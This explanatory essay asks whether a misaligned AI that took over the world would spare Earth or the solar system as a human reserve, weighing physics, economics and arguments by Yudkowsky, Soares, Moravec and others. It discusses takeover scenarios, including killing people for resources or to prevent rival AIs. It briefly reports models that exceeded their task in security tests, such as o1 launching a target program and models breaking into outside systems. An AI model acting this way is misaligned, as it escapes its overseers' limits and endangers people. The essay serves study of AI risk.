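# Would a misaligned AI leave humanity the Earth or the solar system while it expands elsewhere?

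## What a reserve is and the quantities involved

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those that its makers, or humanity as a whole, would endorse. People who study the risks of advanced AI worry that one such system, or many acting together, could gain effectively all power over the world, an event they call a takeover. Possible outcomes for people after a takeover include extinction and a reserve, which is a region that stays fit for human life while the AI uses whatever lies outside it. The reserve might be part of the Earth, all of it, or the entire solar system. No AI has taken over the world, so the evidence about reserves comes from physics, argument, historical comparison and a few limited experiments on present AI systems.

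An AI with that much power would have reason to build a great deal of industry, almost whatever its goal. A system has a goal here if its choices reliably steer events toward some outcome, whether or not it has feelings. Large outcomes take matter and energy. A system that works on mathematics can use more computers, one that makes some product can use more factories, and one that mainly guards its own position can use more of both. Energy may matter most in the long run. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, point out that a civilization with enough energy can make up for most other shortages, for example by desalinating seawater when it lacks fresh water. They conclude that energy is the one limit a spacefaring species cannot get around.

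An AI with modest goals that needed only a few gigawatts would have no use for Jupiter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building AI far more capable than people, thinks such restraint is unlikely. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argues that training probably produces a jumble of goals, and that only one of them has to be open-ended for the system to gain a little from every additional unit of energy. His argument is about AI systems that nobody has yet built. If it is right, the result would be industrial expansion, a self-reinforcing growth of factories, energy supply and computing that starts on Earth and continues into space.

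### Dyson swarms and waste heat

The Sun is the largest source of energy nearby. It puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and nearly all of that light misses the planets and leaves the solar system. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson considered how a civilization that kept growing would use such light. He reasoned that matter and energy set the final limits on growth, and that an industry growing by 1 percent a year becomes a trillion times larger in about 3,000 years. Such a civilization could take apart a planet the size of Jupiter, using as much energy as the Sun puts out in 800 years, and spread the material around its star at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. The layer would be two to three metres thick and would catch all the light. Dyson wanted to know how astronomers might find other civilizations, and he expressly declined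 to predict that any of this would happen in our solar system.

Dyson had written of a "shell", and readers objected that a solid one would not hold together. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, recounts that he agreed a rigid shell was impossible and said he had meant a loose collection of objects, each on its own orbit. One problem with a rigid shell is that, if it is uniform, the Sun's pull on it cancels out wherever the Sun sits inside it. Nothing would keep the shell centred, and a small push could set it drifting until it struck the Sun.

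A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture much of its output. Builders could build one piece by piece, and each piece would start working at once. Even a tiny part of a swarm would capture a lot of energy by human standards. In an undergraduate paper, *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2021) calculates that perfectly efficient collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would need a total area of about 13,500 square kilometres, roughly the size of Montenegro, to match all human energy use in 2019.

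In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) sketch a full-sized swarm made from the planet Mercury. Their model begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Machines mine the planet, turn half of its material into thin mirrors and other collectors, and launch them into orbit. The collectors beam power back, which speeds up the mining. On these assumptions, Mercury is dismantled in 31 years, mostly in the last four. The result depends on full automation and a five-year turnaround from rock to working collector, and Armstrong and Sandberg raise the problem of cooling the planet's core during the work. The 31-year figure is best read as an indication of how quickly such a loop could run if everything worked.

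The energy a swarm captures ends up as waste heat, whether it powers a computer, a furnace or a human body. In space, the only practical way to lose heat steadily is to radiate it away. More efficient machines can get more work out of the energy first, but they still produce waste heat because, as Wright and colleagues explain, energy that does work must eventually leave, usually as heat, unless someone stores it.

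A swarm that caught all the Sun's light would therefore give off as much power as the Sun itself, as infrared radiation, which people can feel as warmth but cannot see. At the distance Dyson chose, its outer surface would be about 277 kelvin, a few degrees above the freezing point of water (calculated here by assuming a complete black layer that radiates only outward). Dyson expected between 200 and 300 kelvin and proposed that astronomers look for the glow. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of these searches, lists seven small stars, out of five million sources, that give off more infrared than expected. Such an excess can have other causes, as Dyson warned early on. A swarm could affect people on a reserve both by cutting off Earth's sunlight and by adding warmth of its own.

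### Earth's share of the sunlight

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion, which agrees with the figure Yudkowsky uses in the MIRI essay. This fraction is the area of Earth's disc, πr², divided by the area of the sphere over which sunlight has spread at Earth's distance, 4πd², where r is 6,378 kilometres and d is 149.6 million kilometres. The whole planet therefore receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight.

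Human needs are far smaller. According to Smith, people used 583.9 exajoules of energy in 2019, which is an average of 18.5 trillion watts, or roughly 2 × 10¹³. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts in food. The last column below is calculated here from the middle one.

| Quantity | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
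| Sunlight that Earth intercepts | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| World energy use | about 2 × 10¹³ | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Metabolism of 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Much of the dispute about reserves depends on the ratio 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. The ratio doesn't account for materials. Earth holds about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets (calculated here from the masses Smith lists), so an AI that spared Earth would lose almost none of the Sun's energy but a good deal of the nearby rock and metal. Jupiter is more than 300 times heavier than Earth, but the giant planets contain very little rock or metal. The ratio also leaves out time. An AI's first factories would be on Earth, and a rule that kept them from growing there could slow its later expansion.

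The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a civilization leaving Earth now could reach before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts its edge 16.5 billion light years away on the standard cosmological model, and estimates that it contains under 5 percent of the galaxies now observable and loses about three each year. The number a civilization could actually reach depends on its speed. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate about 116 million galaxies for probes launched at half the speed of light and 4.1 billion for probes launched at 99 percent of it.

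### Four sizes of reserve

The most generous reserve is the solar system. The AI would leave for other stars, and people would give up the rest of the universe but keep the Sun, every planet and the chance to build in space, up to a Dyson swarm of their own. How much the AI would give up depends on when the share is measured. Armstrong and Sandberg put the Milky Way at about 250 billion stars, so the Sun is about four trillionths of the galaxy's stars. At the start, though, it is the only star the AI has, and the AI would need some of the solar system's resources to leave.

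If the reserve is the whole Earth, people would keep the oceans, the air, the wild species, the cities and the sunlight that reaches the planet. The AI would get the Moon, the other planets and the rest of the Sun's light. Humanity would then live on one planet indefinitely. Energy would hardly be a constraint, since the sunlight Earth intercepts carries more than eight thousand times as much power as people now use. The greater loss would be independence, because an AI that controlled the space around Earth could change the sunlight or the climate whenever it had reason to.

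A reserve on part of the Earth could be a continent, an island or scattered protected zones. Some farmland, landscapes and species would survive there, along with as many people as the land could feed, and industry would replace the rest of the living world. One percent of Earth's surface would still receive, on average, about 90 times as much energy from sunlight as the world now uses (calculated here, with sunlight shared evenly by area). But air, seawater and heat cross any border, so a small reserve would last only if the AI also limited its industry outside the reserve or maintained a barrier or cooling system for the people inside.

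An enclosed habitat is a sealed structure, on Earth, on another world or in orbit, in which machines supply the air, water, warmth and light. People would stay alive in it and could bring whatever culture and knowledge they could carry, but they would lose the planet, including its open country and wild ecosystems, and any means of living without the machines. It needs far fewer of the AI's resources than the other three options. The 800 gigawatts in the table is a minimum, because it counts only the energy in food, and crops turn only a small part of the light they receive into food. Yet even a thousand times that figure is about half a percent of the sunlight that falls on Earth (calculated here). An AI that cared a little about keeping humans alive, and about nothing else to do with them, might therefore prefer the habitat and take the planet.

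### The four views

There are four broad views on whether any of these reserves would come about. One is that an AI would leave Earth alone because space offers so much more matter and energy. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky describes this as a common claim among "e/accs" (effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster) and rejects it. He argues that an AI indifferent to human survival would use Earth and its sunlight too, because even a tiny share of the available resources is worth taking if the AI has no reason to leave it.

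More hopeful writers reply that an AI might care slightly about humans, and that this would be enough if it were willing to give up a tiny share of its resources, such as a billionth, to keep them alive. Earth directly receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. The remaining view is that outside parties might pay or pressure an AI to spare Earth even if it cared nothing for the people on it. Some versions depend on acausal trade, in which agents that never interact cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other would do.

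These views differ over an AI's motives, but they also depend on other questions. Could Earth keep its temperature, sunlight and living systems beside a vast industry? How much energy, material and time would the AI lose by sparing the planet? What would life be like for people on a reserve? If they survived, would losing everything beyond the reserve still be a catastrophe?

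## The view that space offers more than Earth, so an AI would leave Earth alone

People who expect an AI to leave Earth alone usually start with how little of the solar system Earth makes up. Earth catches only a tiny share of the Sun's light and holds about one part in 450 of the combined mass of the planets (calculated here). They argue that an AI with everything else to choose from would go where the resources are and have no conflict with people.

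Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies many smartphone AI features, has made forecasts of this kind for years. In a keynote reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he predicted that AIs would notice, as people did long ago, that most resources are in space and few are in Earth's biosphere. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that he had already told an audience in 2016 that trillions of self-replicating robot factories would occupy the asteroid belt by 2050.

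In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, Schmidhuber says he isn't worried because he thinks it would be wonderful for machines to colonize the Milky Way in a way that humans never could. He doesn't argue there that people would be safe. Some effective accelerationists do conclude that an expanding AI would leave people safe. Yudkowsky wrote his essay in reply to a Twitter post whose author, by his account, thought it impossible to make such an AI care about people and relied only on the size of the solar system.

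### The advantages of space for machines

Astronauts must carry air, water, food and warmth with them, which makes every human mission heavy and expensive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast on the fact that machines can do without most of this. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), parts of which reappear in his book *Robot* (1999), he wrote that sunlit vacuum is deadly to the wet chemistry of life but well suited to mechanics, electronics and optics. In his forecast, a company could send one small "seed" colony to an asteroid or a minor moon, where it could use local material and sunlight to grow into a factory of almost any size.

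Building in space also avoids the energy needed to launch materials from Earth. Each kilogram needs at least 63 megajoules to escape Earth's gravity, compared with about 2.8 for the Moon's (calculated from escape speeds of 11.2 and 2.4 kilometres per second). Real rockets use far more. An AI that wanted large structures in orbit would therefore do better to mine the materials and make most of the parts in space.

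Sunlight is also stronger and steadier in space. A panel above the atmosphere that always faces the Sun receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, roughly seven times the 185 or so that a square metre of ground receives on average, counting night, latitude and cloud. Machines on the ground are also exposed to weather and to air and water that corrode metal. Earth can hold only so much industry before the waste heat makes it too hot.

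Machines in space would need large radiators to shed their heat. A perfect radiator at 27 °C sheds about 920 watts for each square metre of panel, counting both faces. A one-gigawatt data centre would need a little over a square kilometre of panels, even if they absorbed no heat from the Sun or Earth (calculated here). Much of the nearby rock and metal is in Earth itself, and the asteroid belt has only about 3 percent of the Moon's mass. The argument that space offers more than Earth is therefore much stronger for energy than for materials.

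### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to plan around the same advantages. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a research project to put its AI chips on solar-powered satellites. Google's main reason was that a solar panel in the right orbit can, by its account, be up to eight times as productive as one on the ground and generate power almost continuously. It also said that computing in orbit would put less strain on Earth's resources. It planned to launch two prototype satellites with the company Planet by early 2027. Google estimated that the cost of launching and running such a system could come close to the energy costs of a data centre on the ground if launch prices fell below $200 a kilogram, which it thought possible by the mid-2030s.

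In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres, at altitudes between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued the following month that power plants on the ground could not meet AI's demand for electricity without imposing hardship on communities and the environment. He predicted that within two or three years space would be the cheapest place to run AI.

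There was very little computing hardware in orbit at that point by comparison. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched one of the first tests, a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 processor. Large data centres on the ground use tens of thousands of them.

These plans are fair evidence that computing would move towards constant sunlight if launches became cheap enough, but little evidence that an AI would leave Earth alone. Google and Musk's companies have kept building data centres on the ground while they plan for orbit, and the planned orbits are only a few hundred to two thousand kilometres up. The companies also have a reason to look after Earth that an AI might not have, because their owners and customers live there.

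### What would protect Earth

Moravec thought human government would keep Earth fit for people. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who found the forecast alarming, reprinted a passage from *Robot* in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In the passage, Moravec compares people to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He writes that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Taxes and other government coercion could prevent this, "perhaps for a long while".

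*The Age of Robots* describes how the coercion would work. Voters would tax robot companies, live on the proceeds and never give robots the vote. They would require every corporation's software to have company law built in, including human rights and antitrust rules, and law-abiding corporations would act together against any that broke the law. High taxes on large or dangerous plants would push heavy research off the planet. People who wanted to enhance themselves beyond set human limits would have to give up their legal standing as humans, including the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to start a home in space.

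Moravec's machines go to space partly because people make it expensive for them to stay on Earth. His forecast may therefore apply less well to a takeover. Voters would no longer have the power to set taxes, and nobody could rely on a misaligned AI to obey laws that its makers had tried to build into it.

Moravec didn't expect the protection to last even if the laws worked at first. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile of him in *Wired*, he described what might happen if a company went bankrupt and left a research station running in space. The station would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Such machines would compete for material and sunlight, outgrow the machines on Earth and eventually be tempted to use the planet themselves. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he thought the takeover would be swift and painless.

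In a section of *Robot* called "Coddling Earth", Moravec also writes that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever" (passage copied out in Fehlinger, 2001, *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*). In his own synopsis, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he writes that people could make "tame" superintelligences to support them for a while, but that the future belongs to "wild" ones.

Moravec was cheerful about this because he saw the machines as humanity's children and thought they might re-create people in simulation. An extract from his work that accompanies Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes a growing bubble of computing machinery "memorizing the old universe as it consumes it". Even if such a simulation had value, it wouldn't be a reserve, because the actual Earth would be gone.

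James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that living things help keep Earth's climate fit for life (the Gaia hypothesis), thought instead that machines would need a living planet. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), adapted from his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicts that today's AI will lead to electronic beings that design and build themselves, which he calls cyborgs. He expects no war between them and humans, because the cyborgs will need the organic world to keep Earth cool as the Sun grows brighter. Euronews (2019) reported his view that neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures above about 50 °C.

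Lovelock's argument depends on the cyborgs staying on Earth, so it can't simply be combined with an argument that they would prefer to leave. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock’s latest book Novacene*, a discussion of the book, notes that he allows that cyborgs might ask why they should stay on Earth, or whether electronic light collectors could replace photosynthesis. If they left, or found another way to cool the planet, they would no longer need its plants and microbes. The 50 °C limit is also doubtful for machines, since ordinary computer chips run hotter than that.

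Even if cyborgs did need life to cool the planet, they might not need people. Forests and ocean plankton affect the climate whether or not people exist, and a cyborg that valued only cooling might prefer an Earth without human farms and power stations. Lovelock imagined that cyborgs might keep collections of live humans to look at, as people look at the plants in Kew Gardens, but that would depend on their curiosity rather than their need for a cool planet.

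Lovelock also did not claim that the partnership would be permanent. He wrote that cyborgs would need the organic world "initially at least", and hoped that people and other living things could have a peaceful retirement during the first stage of the change. He also described the new age as the end of nearly four billion years of biological life on Earth. *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* (Powell, 2019) describes a later stage in which the machines remake the planet to suit themselves, quite possibly in ways deadly to humans.

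Schmidhuber suggests that superintelligent AIs would not be interested in us. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicts that they will mostly be interested in one another, just as frogs are mostly interested in other frogs. He points out that people are smarter than ants but don't set out to kill them all, and that there are still a great many ants.

The comparison with ants shows that a more intelligent species need not be hostile, but builders still destroy ants' nests without any wish to harm ants. Ants survive as a group largely because people leave most of the soil in place. An AI could be as uninterested in people as people are in ants, while covering much more of the planet. Schmidhuber himself expects hard competition among AIs. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that physical laws and available resources will determine which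 goals help AIs to multiply and become dominant. An AI that left usable land and sunlight alone might be at a disadvantage in such a contest.

### The missing premise

An AI could make Earth uninhabitable even if almost everything Schmidhuber and Moravec say about where machines will go is true. Suppose it eventually used as much power as the Sun puts out, all but a billionth of it away from Earth. The billionth used on Earth would release about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ watts of heat, more than twice the sunlight the planet receives (calculated here).

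The argument that an AI would spare Earth because most of its work would be in space needs another premise, that the AI has some reason not to use Earth as well. Earth's gravity makes its materials hard to remove, but an AI with a large swarm of solar collectors could supply the energy. The minimum needed to lift a kilogram clear of Earth is what sunlight delivers to one square metre of collector in space in about 13 hours (calculated here), and the swarm could supply it even if the real requirement were many times higher. Anything the AI built for use on Earth wouldn't need lifting at all, and it could build on Earth and in space at the same time.

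The AI would have the strongest reason to use Earth's ore, land and energy while its industry was still on the planet, because it would have little else to use. The advantages of space would lead it to move industry elsewhere only after it had built enough to get there.

An AI might still have a reason to leave Earth alone. It might obey laws that protect people, fear some outside power, need Earth's living systems or care about the people on it. Because the solar system is so large, the AI would then give up relatively little by sparing Earth, but that size wouldn't be its reason for doing so. Yudkowsky makes this point by asking why the solar system would need to be large if an AI did want to keep people alive, since human needs are so small.

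## The view that an indifferent AI would use Earth and its sunlight too

An indifferent AI gives no weight to whether humans survive. In a MIRI essay that he first posted on Twitter in 2024, Yudkowsky argues that such an AI would take Earth's sunlight, comparing it to a billionaire whom a stranger asks for a small gift.

### The $77 comparison

An AI that left a gap in its Dyson swarm for Earth would give up only Earth's 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ share of the sunlight. Yudkowsky applies that fraction to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, which he puts at $170 billion, and gets $77.18. Arnault could send a stranger $77 without noticing the loss, but he won't do it just because he is rich; he would have to want something the $77 would bring about.

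An indifferent AI would likewise have no reason to leave Earth its sunlight, because it would get nothing in return for the energy it gave up. Yudkowsky adds that Earth is unlikely to be spared by luck. If Arnault gave away his fortune at random in gifts of $77, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts (calculated here). There are far more things than that he could spend $77 on, so any one of them would probably get nothing.

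Yudkowsky uses the comparison with Arnault only to argue against the claim that the size of the solar system would keep people safe. He isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good. The comparison also doesn't show that a future AI would be indifferent, so people who think an AI might care slightly about humans can accept all of it.

Arnault's refusal looks more reasonable than the AI's would. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost about $616 billion, more than three times his fortune, so he has good reason to turn strangers away, whereas the AI would have only one Earth to spare. People also already have their sunlight, and most of us think it is worse to take $77 from a neighbour than to refuse them a gift. But these differences would matter only to an AI that cared about fairness or harm, which an indifferent AI does not. The comparison illustrates what indifference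 means, but it is a poor basis for predicting how any particular AI would behave.

### Comparative advantage

Even an indifferent AI might find people useful and trade with them, perhaps giving them sunlight in return. Supporters of this idea often cite comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

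Yudkowsky accepts the principle of comparative advantage and illustrates it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Freedonia is faster at both, but in the time it takes to make one hot dog, it could make 2.25 buns, whereas Sylvania could make only 1.5 (calculated here). Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog, so it should specialize in hot dogs. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog leaves both countries better off. Freedonia sends 30 buns and receives 15 hot dogs, a rate of two buns per hot dog.

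| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Output with trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns | 45 hot dogs, no buns |
| Hours of work with trade | 25 | 45 |

Each country still ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

The table compares trade with being left alone and leaves out conquest. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo's model assumes each party owns itself and can refuse to trade. The essay describes a different model, in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal and forces everyone there to make wine or cloth. The dictator would still want an efficient division of labour, but how well the Portuguese did would depend on what the dictator wanted for them. Yudkowsky had written that Ricardo's law doesn't show that Europeans could grow rich by trading peacefully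 with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The essay replies that Ricardo's model does show this, but that Europeans could sometimes grow even richer by taking the land.

An example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates how much more an AI could gain by taking a person's energy than by trading with them. A person can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules. An AI can make a hamburger with 5 joules and a cat video with 20. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy of one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20, saving 10 joules. If the AI took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos. Trade would be better for the AI only if seizing the energy took more than 9,990 joules (calculated here).

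Much depends on how hard it would be to take what people have. As long as people could resist, hide or sabotage equipment, an AI might do better to pay them for it. After a takeover, seizing land or sunlight could take little effort.

People might not earn enough to live on even if the AI respected their property. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines which party should do which task, but doesn't guarantee that anyone's wage will buy enough food. If AI labour became cheap enough and new AI workers were easy to add, the market price of human labour would fall towards zero. Human workers would then compete for land and energy with AIs that could make better use of both.

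Horses are a real case of this kind. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes how railways increased the need for horses for a long time, because growing traffic created more short journeys to and from the stations. Some people in the nineteenth century had expected railways to replace horses. Once cars, trucks and farm machines could do nearly everything a horse could do, the number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million by 1970. Lowenstein argues that people didn't love horses enough to keep huge areas of land growing feed for them.

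Horses never owned that land, and their owners decided how many to breed. People own property and can make contracts, but someone has to enforce those protections, and after a takeover that would be the AI. People kept many of the remaining three million horses for pleasure, so fondness saved some horses, though not the farmland that had fed the rest.

### Whether people are like ants to an AI

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) agrees that we don't, but disputes the usual explanation that ants are too weak to have anything we couldn't simply take. She lists many jobs ants could do for people, such as clearing pipes, driving off other insects and finding leaks inside walls.

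She also estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 of sugar, and she allows $5 in case they want more than subsistence. Meat ants take weeks to strip a small animal's carcass, so she estimates that a colony could carry about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs. Ants could then clean the floor for around $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

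These rough guesses leave out hygiene and the trouble of getting the ants to leave afterwards, but they make it plausible that ants' labour would be worth trading for if anyone could arrange it. Grace thinks the obstacle is communication, whereas an AI could talk to us. Nobody can tell ants what to do or promise them anything in return, and ants may not have the memory to keep their side of a bargain.

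Communication might be harder than that. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would struggle to give sensible instructions to a system far more intelligent than they are. But he is writing about people directing an AI, and an AI that hired people could keep its requests simple. Grace points out that even a crude message would be enough for some trades. For example, if we could tell ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

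Grace's honey bargain resembles a reserve, since the ants stay alive and get the garden while the people get the house. An AI might offer people safety in return for moving off land it wanted, if that were easier than removing them by force. It would have reason to make the offer only while people could cause it some trouble.

Grace also concedes that ants can do things humans can't, whereas an AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point. She suggests only that humans might keep some niche uses for a while. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in response to Grace, Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Nate Soares argues that an AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. He thinks humans are unlikely to be the best partner those atoms could make.

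### What an indifferent AI would want from Earth

Soares also looks at what the AI could gain from Earth itself, starting with the energy stored in living things. He says, from memory, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. That is the right order of magnitude for land. If plants hold about 450 billion tonnes of carbon and their dry matter yields 18 megajoules a kilogram, the plants on an average square metre of land store about as much energy as seven days of sunlight (calculated here).

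On the same assumptions, though, all the plants on Earth contain only as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in about 26 hours, and the AI could burn them only once. The Sun puts out that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Soares replies that the comparison with the Sun is irrelevant, because an indifferent AI would consider whether the biosphere held more energy than it would take to collect. He adds that extra energy early on could speed up the AI's thinking or its space probes, bringing a few more galaxies within reach.

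Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented on *But why would the AI kill us?*, says the gain from burning the biosphere is negligible compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth liveable while it built its industry. On these figures he is probably right. The stored energy might matter to an AI that was short of power in its first weeks, but it would be a poor reason to destroy the biosphere once the AI had any large source of energy in space.

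The loss of sunlight is the more serious danger in Soares's list. An AI that enclosed the Sun in a Dyson swarm would freeze Earth even if it never attacked anyone. Christiano worries less about this than about the damage that rapid industrial growth would do to Earth's climate first, which he finds more plausible. Both dangers would come from the AI's use of energy, so they don't depend on whether it has any use for human bodies or forests.

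In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky use chimpanzees to argue that abundant resources elsewhere wouldn't protect Earth. People have a great deal of land and still destroy chimpanzee habitat, because they can use both. An AI could likewise use both Earth and the asteroids.

Soares's other reason is that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than building every part of the AI's infrastructure to withstand a rival, or watching everyone closely enough to stop them from building one, though guarding people might take such an AI very little effort. An AI could also meet the threat by taking away people's computers and chip factories, so this reason would apply most strongly against leaving people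 a reserve where they kept advanced industry.

Soares says his essay explains what an indifferent AI would do and doesn't argue that an AI would be indifferent. In the comments he says people are unlikely to end up confined to the solar system with limited technology. He doesn't claim to be certain that humanity would get nothing, and he accepts that an AI might sell stored copies of human minds to aliens. Christiano thinks an indifferent AI might kill people for resources, but he considers other ways AI could kill people more likely. Powerful AIs might fight one another and, to win, take what people need. Weaker AIs might kill many people while taking over, or an AI might want something specific that conflicts with human survival.

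### Whether an AI would always want more

These arguments assume that the AI always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky's simplest defence of that assumption in the MIRI essay is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from the book's online companion, adds that users don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests, so a competitive industry is unlikely to produce one.

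Training that rewards success on hard problems also tends to reward persistence. Yudkowsky compares this with the chess program Stockfish, which has nothing like human passion but fights for every pawn because its search for winning positions leads it to. A programmer could make a version that gave pawns away when it calculated that a win was certain, but that version wouldn't be simpler.

In a 2024 security exercise, the target program failed to start, so OpenAI's o1 model found a way to launch it and extract the answer. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations' systems during security evaluations. These cases are good evidence that AI systems will go well beyond what their developers intended to finish a task, but weaker evidence that they seek unlimited resources. A system can pursue a goal persistently without seeking more resources,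 as the chess engine Stockfish does when it plays for every small advantage but never tries to acquire a second computer.

The case for unlimited wants is more theoretical. Yudkowsky argues that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar claim about planning. They think a system that pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, stops, and also avoids building anything that would push harder.

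One worry is that a "satisficer", a system that aims for a good enough outcome instead of the best one available, might build an AI that is not so limited. Suppose its goal is only to have a comfortable supply of energy. Building a second AI that gathers as much energy as possible would also achieve that goal, and nothing in the goal rules it out. A system that also tried to minimize its own work might even prefer this option if it took less work. To be safe, the system's goal would have to cover what its successors do as well as its own energy supply.

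An AI's wants could be limited but still very large. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, Soares and Yudkowsky note that an AI content with one solar system or one galaxy would still endanger the people living in it.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* takes modest wants more seriously. It starts from the possibility that training will leave AIs with some unintended wants that take few resources to satisfy. It proposes that developers consider satisfying them, because refusing needlessly would give the AI a reason to work against its developers. One condition is that doing so shouldn't make the AI substantially more ambitious. The proposal concerns AIs that people still control, so it doesn't show that a system able to take over the world would have modest wants.

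In a middle case, an AI always gains something from more energy, but less and less. Suppose its satisfaction is x/(x + 1), where x is its energy income and an income of 1 would leave it half satisfied. Its satisfaction can never exceed 1. If the whole Sun gave it an x of a trillion, Earth's share of the light would raise its satisfaction by about 4.5 × 10⁻²² (calculated here). A perfectly indifferent AI would still take the light if doing so had no drawbacks. But almost any drawback would outweigh the gain, including a slight risk of damaging the swarm. So an AI with limited wants might spare Earth for trivial reasons, which a change in its circumstances could easily remove.

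Yudkowsky's other reply is that modest AIs wouldn't prevent ambitious ones from appearing, just as people who stop working after earning a million dollars didn't prevent Elon Musk from existing. That seems right while many companies are building AIs. It is less clear after a takeover, because a modest AI that already controlled the world could stop anyone from building a more ambitious one. But it would have to guard against rivals for as long as it lasted, and might want a lot of industry to do so.

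### Whether AIs would conserve people as people conserve nature

People have no economic need for most wild species and still try to save many of them. Some hope that AIs would do the same for us. Soares and Yudkowsky reject this hope in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, mainly because they expect AIs to end up with strange wants, and the drive to preserve nature seems to them peculiar to humans. As early evidence, they cite "AI psychosis", a term for cases in which chatbots seem to feed users' delusions. Such cases suggest that training can produce behaviour that developers didn't want. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI would care about conservation, since present systems learn from human writing, which is full of concern for nature.

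Even if an AI had a humanlike drive to conserve, Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that people would like the results. Humans choose what to protect according to their other tastes. They campaign for pandas, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out with little notice. Many would get rid of malaria mosquitoes, and might want to alter parasites such as screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living animals, so that they caused less pain. An AI could similarly want to change parts of human life, and might breed people who never felt lonely or had no interest in music.

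The screwworm is a better example than the gastric-brooding frog, because the United States spent decades driving the parasite out by releasing sterilized flies. Biologists described the first gastric-brooding frog only in the 1970s, and both known species disappeared by the mid-1980s, probably because of disease, so the frogs may have died out before anyone could have saved them. Nobody has redesigned a wild parasite to be less harmful, and Soares and Yudkowsky are guessing about what people would do with far better technology.

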